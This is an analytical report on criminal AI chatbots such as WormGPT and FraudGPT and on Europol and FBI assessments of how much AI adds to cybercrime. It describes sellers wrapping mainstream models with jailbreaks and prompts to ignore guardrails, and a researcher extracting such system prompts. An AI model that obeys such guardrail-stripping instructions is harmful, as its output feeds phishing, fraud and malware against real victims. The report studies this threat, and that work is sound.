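# Criminal AI tools and police assessments of what they add to cybercrime

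## The cybercrime market and the first criminal chatbots

Criminal chatbots are chatbots that sellers market for crimes such as writing scam emails, malicious software or fake bank pages. Like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, they run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and code. The makers of mainstream models build in guardrails to make them refuse harmful requests, while sellers of criminal chatbots promise models without them. The two best-known products, WormGPT and FraudGPT, went on sale in the summer of 2023. Europol and the FBI have since warned that AI strengthens cybercriminals.

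Uplift is what AI adds to what a person or group could do without it. Cybercriminals could already do a lot before AI, because they could rent much of what they could not build.

### Crime for rent

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces how cybercrime-as-a-service developed, the trade in which criminals rent or buy ready-made tools, access and labour from one another. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into networks themselves. As the scene grew, newcomers ("skids" in forum slang) started out with other people's tools, which they barely understood. The tools were hard to use, so some people began selling help with setting them up. Eventually the toolmakers found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together.

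By 2022 this trade covered most stages of an attack, according to Europol's *Cyber-attacks*, and none of it required a chatbot. "Initial access brokers" sell stolen passwords and other ways into companies' systems. Phishing services send messages that trick people into giving up passwords, money or access. Other suppliers install a customer's malicious software on victims' machines, or disguise it from antivirus programs. The developers of ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment, lend their platform to "affiliates" for a share of the proceeds. One data-stealing program, Raccoon Stealer, rented for $200 a month, and its users are thought to have taken personal data from more than two million people. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concludes in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* that, with ransomware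 for rent, causing havoc no longer takes advanced knowledge of computing.

Some of the work is still hard. Once inside a network, attackers have to map it, move from machine to machine and gain wider permissions. Europol says they combine several tools depending on what they find. Hughes and colleagues say that administration, customer management and turning the proceeds into spendable money keep many criminal businesses small.

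The people in this market want different things from it. Users of hacking forums, many of them beginners, swap tools, tips and boasts. Fraud networks deceive people with romance scams or fake invoices, so they need persuasive messages more than code. Ransomware groups break into organisations and extort them. Hacktivists attack computer systems for a political cause. The pro-Russian groups that Europol describes mostly flood European websites with traffic until the sites stop responding.

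### Two kinds of uplift

A capability gain lets an actor complete an attack that was previously beyond them. A gain in scale lets an actor do more of what they already did, faster or with less labour. Public discussion tends to treat the two as the same, although they require different evidence.

An invented example shows how harm can grow even when a fraudster gains no new capabilities. A fraudster chats with 20 people at a time and deceives 5% of them, which makes one victim. With an AI model writing the messages, the same fraudster keeps up 200 conversations. The messages are clumsier and deceive only 2% of the targets, but 2% of 200 is four victims, so the harm quadruples. With ten times as many conversations, the fraudster deceives more people than before as long as the success rate stays above 0.5%, a tenth of the original rate.

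If a novice who has never broken into anything gets into a company's network with AI's help, that is a capability gain. It adds one victim, whereas the fraudster added three, so no one can tell from a count of victims or losses which kind of uplift produced it.

The rental market makes it harder to prove that a chatbot has made a criminal more capable. A beginner who can't write a password stealer himself might get a chatbot to do it, but he could also rent a better one for $200 a month, so the chatbot only saves him that fee. A convincing case requires an attack that he could not have carried out with his own skills and the tools and services for sale.

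### WormGPT

WormGPT was the criminal chatbot that became famous, but it was not the first. For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. The earliest, CodeGPT, was advertised on 12 April 2023.

A forum user called "Last" announced WormGPT in March 2023 and put it on sale on 28 June. *Dark AI tools*, a reconstruction of the episode by the security company Outpost24, gives the prices as €100 a month, €550 a year or €5,000 for a private installation. Last's advertisement, which Krebs on Security (2023) reproduced, offered an alternative to ChatGPT "that lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He later told a forum user that malware written with it would almost certainly evade most antivirus programs.

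According to its seller, WormGPT was built on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. GPT-J is open, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machine, where EleutherAI cannot see how it is used. The security firm Trustwave called it "relatively outdated". Last said that his team had trained it further on a large body of data, reportedly about malware, but he never disclosed which data. Outsiders therefore could not examine the one thing that would have made WormGPT more than a free download. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* nevertheless presents the training on malware code, phishing templates and business emails as fact.

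WormGPT became known through a single email. In July 2023 Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with the email-security firm SlashNext, gained access to the tool and asked it for a message pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. In his post, syndicated as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), he called the results "unsettling" and the email "remarkably persuasive". Kelley had used a working product, which most later commentators had not. But he was the only judge of the email, and he reported no trial on recipients and no comparison with what ChatGPT or a competent fraudster would have written. The same post describes a forum user recommending ordinary ChatGPT for polishing scam emails. When Trustwave put reworded versions of WormGPT's showcase requests to ChatGPT, it got much the same email and script.

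The press was less cautious. More than 100 news sites covered WormGPT, according to *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024), and one ran the headline "ChatGPT's Evil Twin WormGPT is Secretly Entering Emails, Raiding Banks".

On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs identified Last by name as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Last told Krebs on Security that about 200 customers had paid, that he now blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime, and that he wanted people to see WormGPT as "uncensored" and not as a criminal tool. He also said that it was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, which gets a model to answer requests that its guardrails should block. He insisted that WormGPT's large dataset was the "game changer".

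Within a day or so of the article, he closed the project and blamed the publicity. The service had lasted six weeks. In his farewell message, which Outpost24 preserved, he called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and told customers, some of whom had bought yearly or lifetime licences, that they could get the same results, or better, without it.

Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that took payments for WormGPT and received 84 transfers worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The final transfer arrived about a month after WormGPT closed. The researchers had also paid for access through a WormGPT website and received nothing, and other buyers complained of the same on forums. Last had already disowned every website in July, saying that anyone selling outside his two forum threads was a reseller or a scammer. The payments are therefore good evidence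 of demand but much weaker evidence of how many criminals obtained a chatbot.

Some people did use WormGPT. On 21 July a customer posted the address of its programming interface. The interface had no password, so for a while anyone could use WormGPT for free. In *Hype vs. Reality*, David Sancho and Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security firm Trend Micro doubted nearly everything else on offer that summer, but they thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model advertised on its home forum. It could write fluent emails and some code. Kelley, Krebs and Outpost24 traced no victims to it.

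### FraudGPT

Even less information is available about FraudGPT. The security company Netenrich reported in July 2023 that the tool had been circulating on messaging channels since 22 July. The seller advertised it as a bot for writing targeted phishing emails, making cracking tools and "carding" (abusing stolen payment cards), at $200 a month and up to $1,700 a year. SecureWorld (2023) soon repeated the description and prices for a wider readership.

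Netenrich judged FraudGPT's abilities from the seller's own publicity, which it called "promoted content". Trustwave relied on a demonstration video that showed the bot producing a fake bank page and scam text messages. It also found monthly prices from $90 to $200 on different boards and could not tell whether one seller was varying his price or someone was imitating him. Lin and colleagues also paid for FraudGPT and again received no access. At $200 a month, it would have cost as much as Raccoon Stealer, which demonstrably worked.

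The seller described himself as a go-between who had no part in developing the bot. Within days he was also selling DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. Sancho and Ciancaglini found this implausible, since a dedicated team would need months and a good deal of computing power to build one custom model, let alone four. They found no concrete proof that any of the products worked. They guessed that the products were wrappers, which pass the user's requests to someone else's model and add little of their own, in this case perhaps a stolen account and a jailbreak. On 3 August the seller began deleting his advertisements and videos, including those for FraudGPT.

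Advertising for these bots claimed 3,000 satisfied users or confirmed sales. Outpost24 found the same seller claiming "over 3,000+ confirmed sales" as his total since 2019 across several underground marketplaces, where he sold other illegal services. The number most likely counts everything he had ever sold, so it is worthless as an estimate of FraudGPT's subscribers.

### Later products under the old names

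Both names stayed in use after the products were gone. Imitators appeared within weeks, and the security firm Sophos found that forum users were soon calling several of them scams. Some answered requests for help with a crime with a standard refusal, which Baron and Wojtyla took as a sign that they were running on ChatGPT. Others turned out to depend on OpenAI. When the company retired two old models on 4 January 2024, three criminal chatbots collected by Lin and colleagues (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working.

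Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two newer chatbots called WormGPT, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025. He got each one to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's words. One was a wrapper on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore Grok's guardrails. The other's prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open model from the French company Mistral. A chatbot's description of its own construction is weak evidence, because it can be wrong or follow a false script. Leaked instructions are better evidence, since a seller has little reason to plant the name of a model he is passing off as his own.

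Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the modern WormGPTs share "zero code" with the original and are often thin wrappers around commercial models. It says FraudGPT has also become a basic wrapper, which most buyers use to run frauds rather than to engineer complex malware. Rapid7 does not show the code comparison, but the claim fits what Simonovich found.

The most alarming account comes from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It tested "WormGPT 4", on sale since September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and a free rival named KawaiiGPT. It describes both as purpose-built models, but acknowledges that WormGPT 4's makers will neither confirm nor deny having trained a model. In its tests the two chatbots produced phishing messages, ransom notes and working scripts, including a rudimentary one for locking files.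 Unit 42 concludes that novices can now launch operations that once required a knowledgeable hacker, which would be a capability gain. But its researchers did not attack anything with the material they generated. They also write that such a tool leaves the user free to focus "solely on breaching the target system", which is the part the novice could not do.

Nearly all of these observers sell protection against the threat they describe. Kelley's post on WormGPT ends by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's email filter, Simonovich's recommends his employer's products by name, and Baron and Wojtyla work for a company that sells AI defences against AI attacks. This commercial interest is a reason to discount their adjectives more than their observations. It also makes a vendor more credible when it plays the danger down. Trend Micro had a commercial interest in treating FraudGPT as real,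 but its researchers reported that they could find only advertisements and demo videos.

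## Tests of criminal chatbots and studies of criminal forums

Sellers' advertisements are little evidence of whether criminal chatbots work. Researchers have tried to find out more by testing the products and reading what criminals tell one another about AI.

### Testing the products

Lin and colleagues ran the main product test in 2023. They counted 212 products. Only 14 were services for sale, like WormGPT, and the other 198 were free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can set up a customised chatbot. The researchers identified eight models behind all these products: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two open models without guardrails.

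They obtained nine of the 14 services. From the sellers' own advertisements they took 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing sites, and they put each request to every product three times. To pass, a response had to come in the right format, get past an automated detector, and either run properly (code and web pages) or read easily (emails). These are the shares of responses that passed every check:

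| Service | Price | Malicious code | Phishing emails | Phishing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
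| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price did not predict quality. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, matched or outperformed BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, in every category. Only five of the requests were for emails, so each email score is based on about 15 responses. WolfGPT also scored high partly because its emails were short. They averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer words that the spam filter would find suspicious.

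The free projects did worse. On average, a little over a quarter of their responses to requests for code passed, as did about one in twenty of their emails. These averages overstate how well free projects perform overall, because the researchers included only those that had already given at least one usable answer to a malicious request.

Lin and colleagues warn that the scores measure the quality of the output, not whether it would work on a victim, so they ran two further experiments. In the first, they asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in the open-source software VICIdial, and tested the programs on a vulnerable copy. Of the 50 programs the services produced, 22 ran but none succeeded, and eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. In the second, on a training platform with deliberately simple weaknesses, seven of 39 programs worked, so the chatbots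 could produce textbook attacks but couldn't adapt them to a particular target.

In the second experiment, 83 American adults looked at genuine and fraudulent emails and websites. They recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, but only 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. For websites the figures were 73% and 58%. The chatbots' phishing was less convincing than ordinary phishing, but the setting was artificial. The researchers had hidden the senders' addresses and the web links, and the participants were so wary that they also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails.

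Even if a chatbot got a perfect score, the criminal would still have to do most of the work. A fraudster with a good phishing email still has to deliver it, find someone who believes it and turn the stolen password into money. The test also didn't compare the chatbots' code with what the same customer could have rented. Lin and colleagues point out that the chatbots cost less than conventional malware, such as a worm on sale for $399, but the buyer of the worm gets a finished program. The models are also long out of date, so the scores can't be used to judge what a criminal could get from AI in 2026.

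### The Cambridge forum study

People who got real help from AI would probably mention it to one another. Hughes and colleagues looked for such accounts in the archive of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which holds more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They kept every thread in which at least one post contained a word such as "GPT", "Claude", "AI", "prompt" or "model". After they discarded threads begun before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, 97,895 remained, running to December 2025. This total includes threads that are not about AI and crime, because "model" and "prompt" often come up in other conversations and some threads mention AI only once in passing.

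Two researchers closely read 3,203 of the 97,895 threads. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical program had found in the data. An AI model running on their own equipment picked the other 2,603 after sorting all the threads by whether the writers had used AI to overcome a barrier, had changed how they worked, were using AI to code, were only discussing AI, or were doing none of these.

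The model labelled 106 threads "overcoming barriers", which is close to the definition of a capability gain, but that count is worthless. When the researchers read the threads that the model had picked, about four in five were relevant to AI and coding, but the specific label was almost always wrong. They had checked 100 threads beforehand and found the model's work acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads carried the labels for overcoming barriers or changing practice. They abandoned the labels and treated the 2,603 threads as a single pool.

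The pool was also lopsided, consisting largely of long discussions of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and lets AI write it. Such discussions were rare in the other samples, and the authors say the pool would have been wholly misleading by itself. The bias is useful for studying capability gains, however, because about four-fifths of the close reading went to the threads most likely to contain a beginner's success story, and the researchers still found hardly any.

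Forum members talked a great deal about criminal chatbots, mostly to ask for free access or to speculate about the future of hacking. Some complained that the tools produced no usable code without an expert's guidance. Hughes and colleagues saw "no significant evidence" that anyone had successfully used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. Interest declined from early 2024.

They also quote a seller's admission that his product was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. They withhold the product's name and date the post to the second quarter of 2024, but the wording is almost identical to WormGPT's farewell message of August 2023, which Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* quotes and names. Both quotations are almost certainly of the same admission, not of similar admissions by two sellers.

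Ordinary chatbots were more useful. One member had spent an hour trying other people's scripts for a routine email task before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. But members repeatedly warned that you have to understand code to spot the AI's mistakes, and most of the success stories came from day jobs and hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or to make remote-control malware harder to detect. When one member posted his method for getting malware past Windows' built-in antivirus with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that malware like this would give threat analysts very little work.

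Beginners had little use for AI coding because they could already get ready-made scripts, sometimes for free.

### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI caught on among forum members whose businesses already depended on volume. They used it to fill websites with articles that would rank in Google and earn advertising money, to make social media bots look more human, and to write e-books for sale. Many of these schemes brought in a few hundred dollars a week at best. They also took a surprising amount of manual work, because search engines and social networks penalise content that looks automated.

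Romance fraudsters used AI to talk to more victims at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. One man described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making video calls with a faked face. These uses do more than speed up typing, although impersonation with faked video was already an established practice before generative AI. On corporate fraud with cloned voices or faked video, the researchers mostly found people discussing news reports.

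These are gains in scale, and competition reduces some of them. The hypothetical fraudster in the previous section gained because his success rate fell by less than his volume rose. When all fraudsters do the same, potential victims grow warier and everyone's success rate falls. Forum members complained about this. They also said that some lonely people now talked to chatbots instead of to them, and that Google's AI summaries were reducing visits to their spam sites.

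### Guardrails as friction

Guardrails slowed criminals but did not stop them. From late 2024, members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues read complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many turned to open models that they could run at home, where no company could block a jailbreak. Those models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware.

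This is fairly good evidence, because criminals have no reason to praise AI companies. Lin and colleagues' test supports the same conclusion. When they asked the free projects for phishing sites, about half of the responses were refusals on ethical grounds, even though the projects' creators had set them up for malicious use.

But guardrails matter only for requests that look criminal. Someone who wants help with a database or a mailing script can get it by asking, even if the program will be used for crime. That limits what guardrails could do about the main change of 2026.

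Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. From January, forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. They used it overwhelmingly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. Others announced finished programs but then couldn't make money from them. Some members discussed AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a series of steps with little human direction, but people mostly used them for dull administrative work and for running bots.

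Claude's spread among criminals shows that their earlier scepticism about AI could change. They adopted the coding tool quickly once it was good enough, and skilled criminals still got the most out of it.

### Other surveys of the forums

Earlier surveys had found even less. In 2023 Sophos examined four forums and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Members of the more professional Russian-language forums mainly discussed what AI might do in future, while less skilled users on the English-language forums shared simple malware, none of it new. The administrator of XSS, a Russian-language forum, installed a chatbot based on ChatGPT for members, but it refused to tell them how to write malware.

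About a year later, Sophos' follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, reported a slight shift but still plenty of scepticism. According to TechRepublic's *IT Leaders Fear AI-Driven Cybersecurity Costs Will Soar*, Sophos had found fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, and more than 600 threads about buying and selling access to networks.

Sancho and Ciancaglini, the Trend Micro researchers who doubted FraudGPT, concluded in 2023 that AI had not disrupted the criminal underground. In the same report, they wrote that people could now create malware without knowing how to code, which would be a gain in capability. Their examples don't support that claim. The researchers describe developers who produced code faster and a bulk-mailing program whose author had added ChatGPT to draft the spam.

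*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is the closest comparison with the Cambridge study. It covers 163 threads written by 1,661 people on 21 forums between January and July 2025. The most common theme, how to misuse mainstream products, made up about a quarter of the discussion, closely followed by criminal AI products. Forum members named 27 criminal products, but mentioned 21 of them only once or twice. They saw more promise in AI for scams than for malware. One malware developer wrote that good malware "still requires advanced technical knowledge", though he wondered whether he was just trying to protect his job.

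Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* is a news report on the same 163 threads, so it is not separate evidence. Its headline goes further than the researchers, who concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. Dupont told Help Net Security that he expected scammers to benefit sooner than malware writers, partly because organisations have AI defences that individuals lack.

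The newest study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, for 32 AI terms. Between 2018 and January 2026, only 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments (0.3%) contained one. Most were in the hacking community, where the share was about 1%. The communities devoted to banks and money laundering had eight mentions in total. The paper's claim that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge seems strong, given the share of about 1% in the hacking community.

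This doesn't necessarily contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found the real uptake in fraud and spam rather than hacking, because a word count measures how often people mention AI, not how often they use it. A fraudster who writes his messages with ChatGPT has no need to mention it when he asks how to launder the proceeds. The Cambridge archive also includes forums devoted to search spam and romance scams, which Dread's fraud communities don't cover.

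Criminals' attitudes have continued to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* describes more recent Sophos research in which some forum members feared that sellers of AI tools would take work from people who write malware by hand. By July 2026, Sophos was reporting in *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026) that attackers had moved beyond experiments and were finishing in days what used to take weeks. It still described the main effect as speed rather than new types of attack.

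### Criminals who do not post

All the forum studies could miss capable criminals who don't discuss their methods where researchers can read them. One member of a forum in the Cambridge archive wrote that the successful few "would never want to attract any attention". Hughes and colleagues accept that they could not see invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations or people who communicate only in private.

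The researchers reply that useful techniques don't stay private for long, because cybercriminals who find something that works tend to sell it or sell lessons in it. If AI had transformed hacking, tools and guides should have appeared on the open forums even if their inventors never posted there. The researchers found almost none for the technical side of cybercrime.

Dupont and colleagues' threads lend this some support. Nearly half came from XSS and Exploit, which they class among the elite forums that vet their members or admit them by invitation, and the mood there was much the same. A market did appear where AI seemed to help. For example, a seller on Exploit advertised an automated caller that would talk to victims and extract their banking codes. The advertisement does not prove that the product works, but it shows that sellers bring AI tools to these forums when they expect buyers.

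The reply is weaker for groups that profit more from using a method than from selling it. A ransomware group with a good AI system has strong reason to hide it from rivals and from the defenders who watch the forums, and none of these researchers could read such a group's private messages. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that forum members may hold back their most valuable knowledge even on vetted forums.

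The argument also has a gap unrelated to secrecy, because criminals can use legitimate AI products instead of criminal ones. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. No criminal market developed, because the legitimate product already did much of the job. A beginner who managed a break-in with an ordinary Claude account would similarly leave little trace in the market for criminal tools.

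For the same reason, a drop in forum posts about a tool doesn't by itself show whether criminals have given up on it or stopped finding it remarkable. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the method worked and became routine. Discussion of criminal chatbots also declined, which they attribute to disappointment. The content of the posts justifies the different interpretations, since spammers reported results and the chatbots' users mostly didn't.

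The most recent forum posts in these studies date from July 2026, before the FBI's alerts later that year.

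## What Europol and the FBI have said, and on what evidence

Police have sources that forum researchers lack, including computers seized from criminals, interviews with suspects and complaints from victims, so they might know about the capable groups that never post on forums. But Europol, the European Union's police agency, and the FBI have used these sources for only some of their warnings about AI.

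### Europol's workshops on ChatGPT

Europol based its March 2023 warning on trying out ChatGPT, not on investigating people who had misused it. Its Innovation Lab held a series of workshops where the agency's specialists in cybercrime, organised crime, counterterrorism, operational analysis and information technology explored how criminals could abuse the chatbot. Europol published the results as *ChatGPT* (2023).

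The specialists used GPT-3.5, the model then behind the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month and said it was less likely to answer harmful requests. When the specialists checked GPT-4, every criminal use they had identified still worked, and some answers were more advanced than GPT-3.5's. The public report gives neither the number of requests nor the success rate. Europol kept a longer version for police forces.

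Europol expected ChatGPT to help people with only basic English write phishing emails without the mistakes that used to give them away. They could adapt the same email to a fake investment or to "CEO fraud", in which the fraudster poses as the boss and orders a payment. Europol also expected ChatGPT to help with propaganda and disinformation, and thought all these uses would make existing crimes faster, larger and more believable.

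Europol went further on hacking. ChatGPT could already write basic malicious tools, and Europol thought this would let someone without technical knowledge attack a victim's system, which would be a capability gain. It called the improved GPT-4 "an invaluable resource" for a would-be criminal with little technical knowledge. But it acknowledged that everything ChatGPT offered was freely available on the internet. ChatGPT's advantage was that users could learn faster by asking follow-up questions.

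Europol's workshops couldn't show that a novice would succeed, because the people questioning ChatGPT were experts, who know what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer. Europol warned that ChatGPT's answers were often plausible but wrong, and forum members later complained that beginners could not spot its mistakes. Europol also wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but its example was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point.

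Europol thought that "dark LLMs" might become a key criminal business model, according to Computing's *Europol*, a news report on the agency's study. WormGPT, a dark LLM, went on sale that June, within months of the study.

### The 2026 threat assessment

Europol's regular Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) has a firmer basis. The latest edition, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that Europol supported in 2025. It also uses Europol experts' knowledge, outside reports and public information, and Europol describes the material as primarily qualitative. Police can learn from an investigation that a gang used a voice bot, but they can't tell from a collection of large cases how many gangs do so, or how many beginners tried a chatbot and gave up.

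AI is most prominent in the chapter on online fraud. Europol says criminal networks outside the EU use generative AI to tailor their stories to European victims and pose more convincingly as bank helpdesks, police officers or company bosses. The networks also use AI to help with code and to write conversation scripts for call-centre staff. Voice bots screen large numbers of potential victims before human operators take over.

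These are gains in scale. A fraud centre that already had scripts and callers can now reach more people, and its staff waste less time on those who would have hung up.

Europol gives no cases to support these statements, although it does for other parts of the fraud business. For example, it describes a Latvian network, arrested in October 2025, that ran at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Criminals rented the phone numbers, and people used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol doesn't attribute any of this to AI, so fraud had reached an industrial scale by other means too. The only AI case it describes in similar detail, with arrests, is a business that sold AI-generated sexual images of children. Police may have good reasons not to publish evidence from open investigations, but outsiders then have to take the claims about fraud on trust.

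Europol's claims about ransomware are vaguer. It says that groups renting out ransomware are trying to attract customers with AI features. It also says that AI tools for assembling code, leaked source code and the rental platforms themselves help criminals make their own versions. It counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

Europol identifies no AI functions in its profiles of individual ransomware groups. Qilin offers its customers attacks that flood a victim's website with traffic, and seems to be automating break-ins through one manufacturer's network devices. DragonForce offers to analyse stolen data and draft call scripts and letters for blackmailing the victim. Europol doesn't say that DragonForce uses a language model for this, although one could do the work. Europol also describes an older service, Phobos, which let customers tailor ransomware attacks with "minimal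 technical expertise", so beginners who rented it could launch such attacks without AI.

Europol calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models, but its only source is a security vendor's article, Unit 42's November 2025 piece on WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. Europol's statement therefore adds no evidence beyond that article. In the fraud chapter, Europol cites unnamed "industry intelligence" that criminals frequently use jailbroken public models, which is more consistent with what other researchers found.

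Europol is also inconsistent about AI agents. In the fraud chapter, it calls their use "a developing driver for crime" and predicts that they will raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels". But in the closing outlook, it says that cybercriminals "have already begun leveraging" agents that can carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement.

Both statements could be true if a few criminals had started and most had not. The second describes only what the agents can do, not what criminals have got them to do. But Europol gives no case or source for the second statement, and it introduces the outlook as examples of what cybercrime might look like in future, so the fraud chapter is probably the better guide to what investigators saw in 2025.

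The assessment contains no evidence of either form of uplift for hacktivists. Europol doesn't mention AI in its account of politically motivated attacks on websites, including those by the pro-Russian network NoName057(16).

Like the security vendors, Europol has a stake in how serious the threat appears. It uses the speed of AI-enabled crime to argue that police forces need their own AI, easier access to data held by online services, and rules that make companies keep the data for longer. These requests may be sensible, but they give the agency a reason to choose more dramatic wording.

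### The FBI's warnings of 2024

The FBI was more restrained. On 8 May 2024, its San Francisco office warned of phishing and of scams that use cloned voices or videos. According to iHLS's *The FBI Releases Warning of AI Voice Cloning Scams*, the FBI said AI gives "augmented and enhanced capabilities to schemes that attackers already use" and makes attacks faster, larger and more automated. The local news site Redwood City Pulse quotes the office as saying tailored messages with correct grammar and spelling are more likely to deceive people.

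The second warning came on 3 December from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects victims' reports. In notice I-120324-PSA, FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), the bureau sorts the uses of AI by medium:

- Text: messages for romance and investment scams, translations for foreign fraudsters, fake social media profiles and content for fraudulent websites.
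- Images: profile photos, forged identity documents, appeals for fake charities and sexual pictures for blackmail.
- Audio: calls in the voice of a relative who supposedly needs money, and imitations of customers to get into their bank accounts.
- Video: live calls with a supposed executive or police officer, and advertisements for fake investments.

The list does not include ransomware or break-ins to company networks. The FBI says AI reduces the time and effort needed to deceive people and corrects errors that might have warned them. Here too, the FBI is describing existing fraud on a larger scale.

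Cloned voices come closest to giving criminals a new ability. A fraudster who speaks no English could always have hired a translator, but few fraudsters could have imitated a particular customer well enough to get into that person's bank account. The FBI doesn't say how often this works and gives no cases.

The FBI also cites no experiment to support its claim that AI makes phishing more convincing. Europol makes the same claim. Better grammar should help, but recipients can still notice a strange sender or an implausible request. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggested the opposite of the agencies' claim, but it is weak evidence about newer models or about what people do in their own inboxes. A better test would send messages from AI and from practised fraudsters to comparable groups of people and count the clicks.

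FBI officials have described hacking in similar terms. According to Paubox, an email-security company, Deputy Assistant Director Jason Bilnoski told a conference that both criminals and states were "absolutely using AI to their advantage", but that attacks still followed the same basic steps, only much faster. In a later notice, the FBI likewise said that criminals had added AI-generated videos to an existing fraud, in which they pose as IC3 staff to rob earlier victims again. The notice updates a warning from April 2025.

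Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, told the RSAC security conference that in the near future AI would help amateurs much more than sophisticated attackers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In their forum research, by contrast, Hughes and colleagues had found that beginners benefited least. Kaiser was talking about newer tools that connect models to other software, which might suit beginners better than a chatbot that gives them code they can't understand. She works for Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection.

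### What victims' complaints can show

The FBI's most detailed figures come from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, which made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI had not published such a figure before, so these reports don't show whether the losses are rising.

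The label "AI related" means only that a complaint mentions AI, not that anyone has established that the criminal used it. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the FBI doesn't say how many of the AI-related ones they checked.

The count can therefore be too low or too high. Victims may not realize that AI wrote the fluent email that fooled them. They may also blame AI for a message that a person wrote, or mention AI because a fake investment fund claimed to trade with it. Reports about such funds could distort the total considerably, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses.

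The share of complaints that mention AI varies widely by type of crime:

| Crime | All complaints | AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
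| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

In business email compromise, fraudsters, often using a hacked or imitated email account, trick a company into sending them a payment. The FBI's full breakdown by crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and doesn't account for the rest, so the true shares for some crimes may be higher.

Phishing is one of the crimes police most often connect with AI, yet it has the lowest share in the table. The most likely explanation is that people can't tell whether AI wrote an email. Victims of investment scams, by contrast, may watch a fake celebrity video or hear about a supposedly miraculous trading program. The figures therefore show where victims notice AI more reliably than where criminals use it.

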